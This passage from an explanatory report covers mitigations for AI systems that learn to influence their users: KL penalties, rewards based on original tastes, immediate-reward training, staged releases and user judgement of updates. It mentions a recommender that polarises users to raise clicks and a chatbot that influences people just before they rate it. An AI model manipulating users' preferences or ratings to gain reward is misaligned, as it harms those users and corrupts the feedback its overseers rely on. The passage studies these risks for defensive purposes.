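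The penalty therefore makes the learned policy and its strategies easier to predict from the reference model, even before any user reacts. Training only approximates the best policy, so the limit is only a guide. The penalty also holds back good replies as much as bad ones and preserves any faults in the reference model. A team that monitors only the average departure from the reference model could miss a large change affecting 2% of users.

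Some developers leave out the penalty. Khatri and colleagues started from a method without it, in line with other reports on large-scale training. In the theoretical model that Cheng and colleagues use, training without the penalty makes the policy collapse onto whichever successful strategies were most likely at the start.

### Rewards that leave out changed tastes

Designers can also try to change the reward so that the agent doesn't benefit from influencing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggested rewarding the number of clicks that a user's original tastes predict. In the earlier example, polarising a strong-left user with eight right-wing posts raised the expected total from 12 clicks to 17.3. Under the revised reward, those eight posts and the 22 left-wing posts that follow are worth 9.6 (8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.4), which is less than 12, so the agent should avoid the sequence.

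This would rule out one kind of strategy in advance if designers could calculate the reward. But nobody can observe a person's original tastes directly, so the agent must estimate them from clicks, which earlier recommendations may already have influenced. Updating the estimate every month would keep the feed from going out of date, but an agent that plans more than a month ahead could again gain by changing the person's tastes before the next update. To separate changes the system caused from other changes, designers would need to know how the person's tastes would have developed without it.

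Some products are also meant to influence their users. In the ADAPT trial, for example, suggestions are meant to work partly by making people look forward to exercise. A reward that excluded every change of preference would exclude this benefit. Someone has to decide which changes are welcome, because that can't be determined from a click log.

A simpler remedy is to count only the immediate reward. This removes the incentive to change someone now for the sake of later clicks, but it also makes the agent ignore delayed harm, such as fatigue from too many reminders. This remedy would not have stopped the chatbot from influencing people just before they rated it.

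### Releasing in stages

A staged release gives a new version to a few users first, then to more if the results are good. This lets a team observe the learned policy before most people encounter it, but it slows the launch and puts the first group at risk. If the system keeps learning, a successful test applies only to the version that people tried, so Cursor runs its checks again before each new release.

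A small release can give a misleading forecast of a full one. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes two cases at the games platform Roblox. A new format for thumbnail images showed no clear benefit in tests before launch, but results improved after each of two launches. Changes to the ranking formula also did better after launch than in tests. Zheng and Zhao suggest that creators redesigned their images only once the new format was widespread, and that during the tests the new version was learning mostly from data shaped by the old one. They give no figures, and other changes at the time of launch could have contributed to the improvements.

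In both cases the tests underestimated a benefit, but a small release could hide a harm in the same way. If a ranking formula rewards sensational posts, creators may not start making more of them until the formula is applied to most of the audience. Zheng and Zhao recommend including a stage in which half the users have each version, and checking whether the measured effect grows with the size of the release. They also recommend tracking which items gain exposure after launch and how users' satisfaction with them changes.

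Rare harms are hard to find in a small release. If a harmful reply occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a test of 10,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing none. At the same rate, 100 million conversations would contain about 10,000 harmful replies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that statistical methods can forecast rare harmful behaviour across up to 1,000 times more queries than were tested. Such a forecast still needs a test that recognises the behaviour.

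### Can users tell whether an update helped?

Companies often rely on users to notice when an update has made a system worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested whether 280 people could do this in a simple game where an agent moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. Participants corrected the agent's moves, and the system then switched to the policy that best matched their corrections, chosen from the nearby policies in a ready-made set. The researchers warned all participants that an update could make the agent worse.

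Some participants compared the old and new agents on the board where they had given their corrections. When the update had lowered the agent's average score across 18 boards, 42.0% of their choices favoured the better agent, less than the 50% expected from guessing. Others watched the two agents on a board the researchers had chosen because the agents' scores differed most on it. They chose correctly 72.7% of the time.

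When an update improved play on the board they were watching, the first group recognised it 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% in the other group. They had good evidence about one situation but applied it to all the others. A person who corrects an assistant and sees it get the same request right next time is in a similar position.

Users of a feed or chatbot have less information than these participants, who knew the scoring rules and saw both versions side by side. Developers could show users comparisons that highlight the largest differences, but choosing those comparisons requires a measure of what counts as better. Satisfaction with the demonstration was a poor substitute for such a measure. Participants who saw the original board gave it the highest rating for showing how their feedback had changed the agent, even though it had made them worse at spotting harmful updates.
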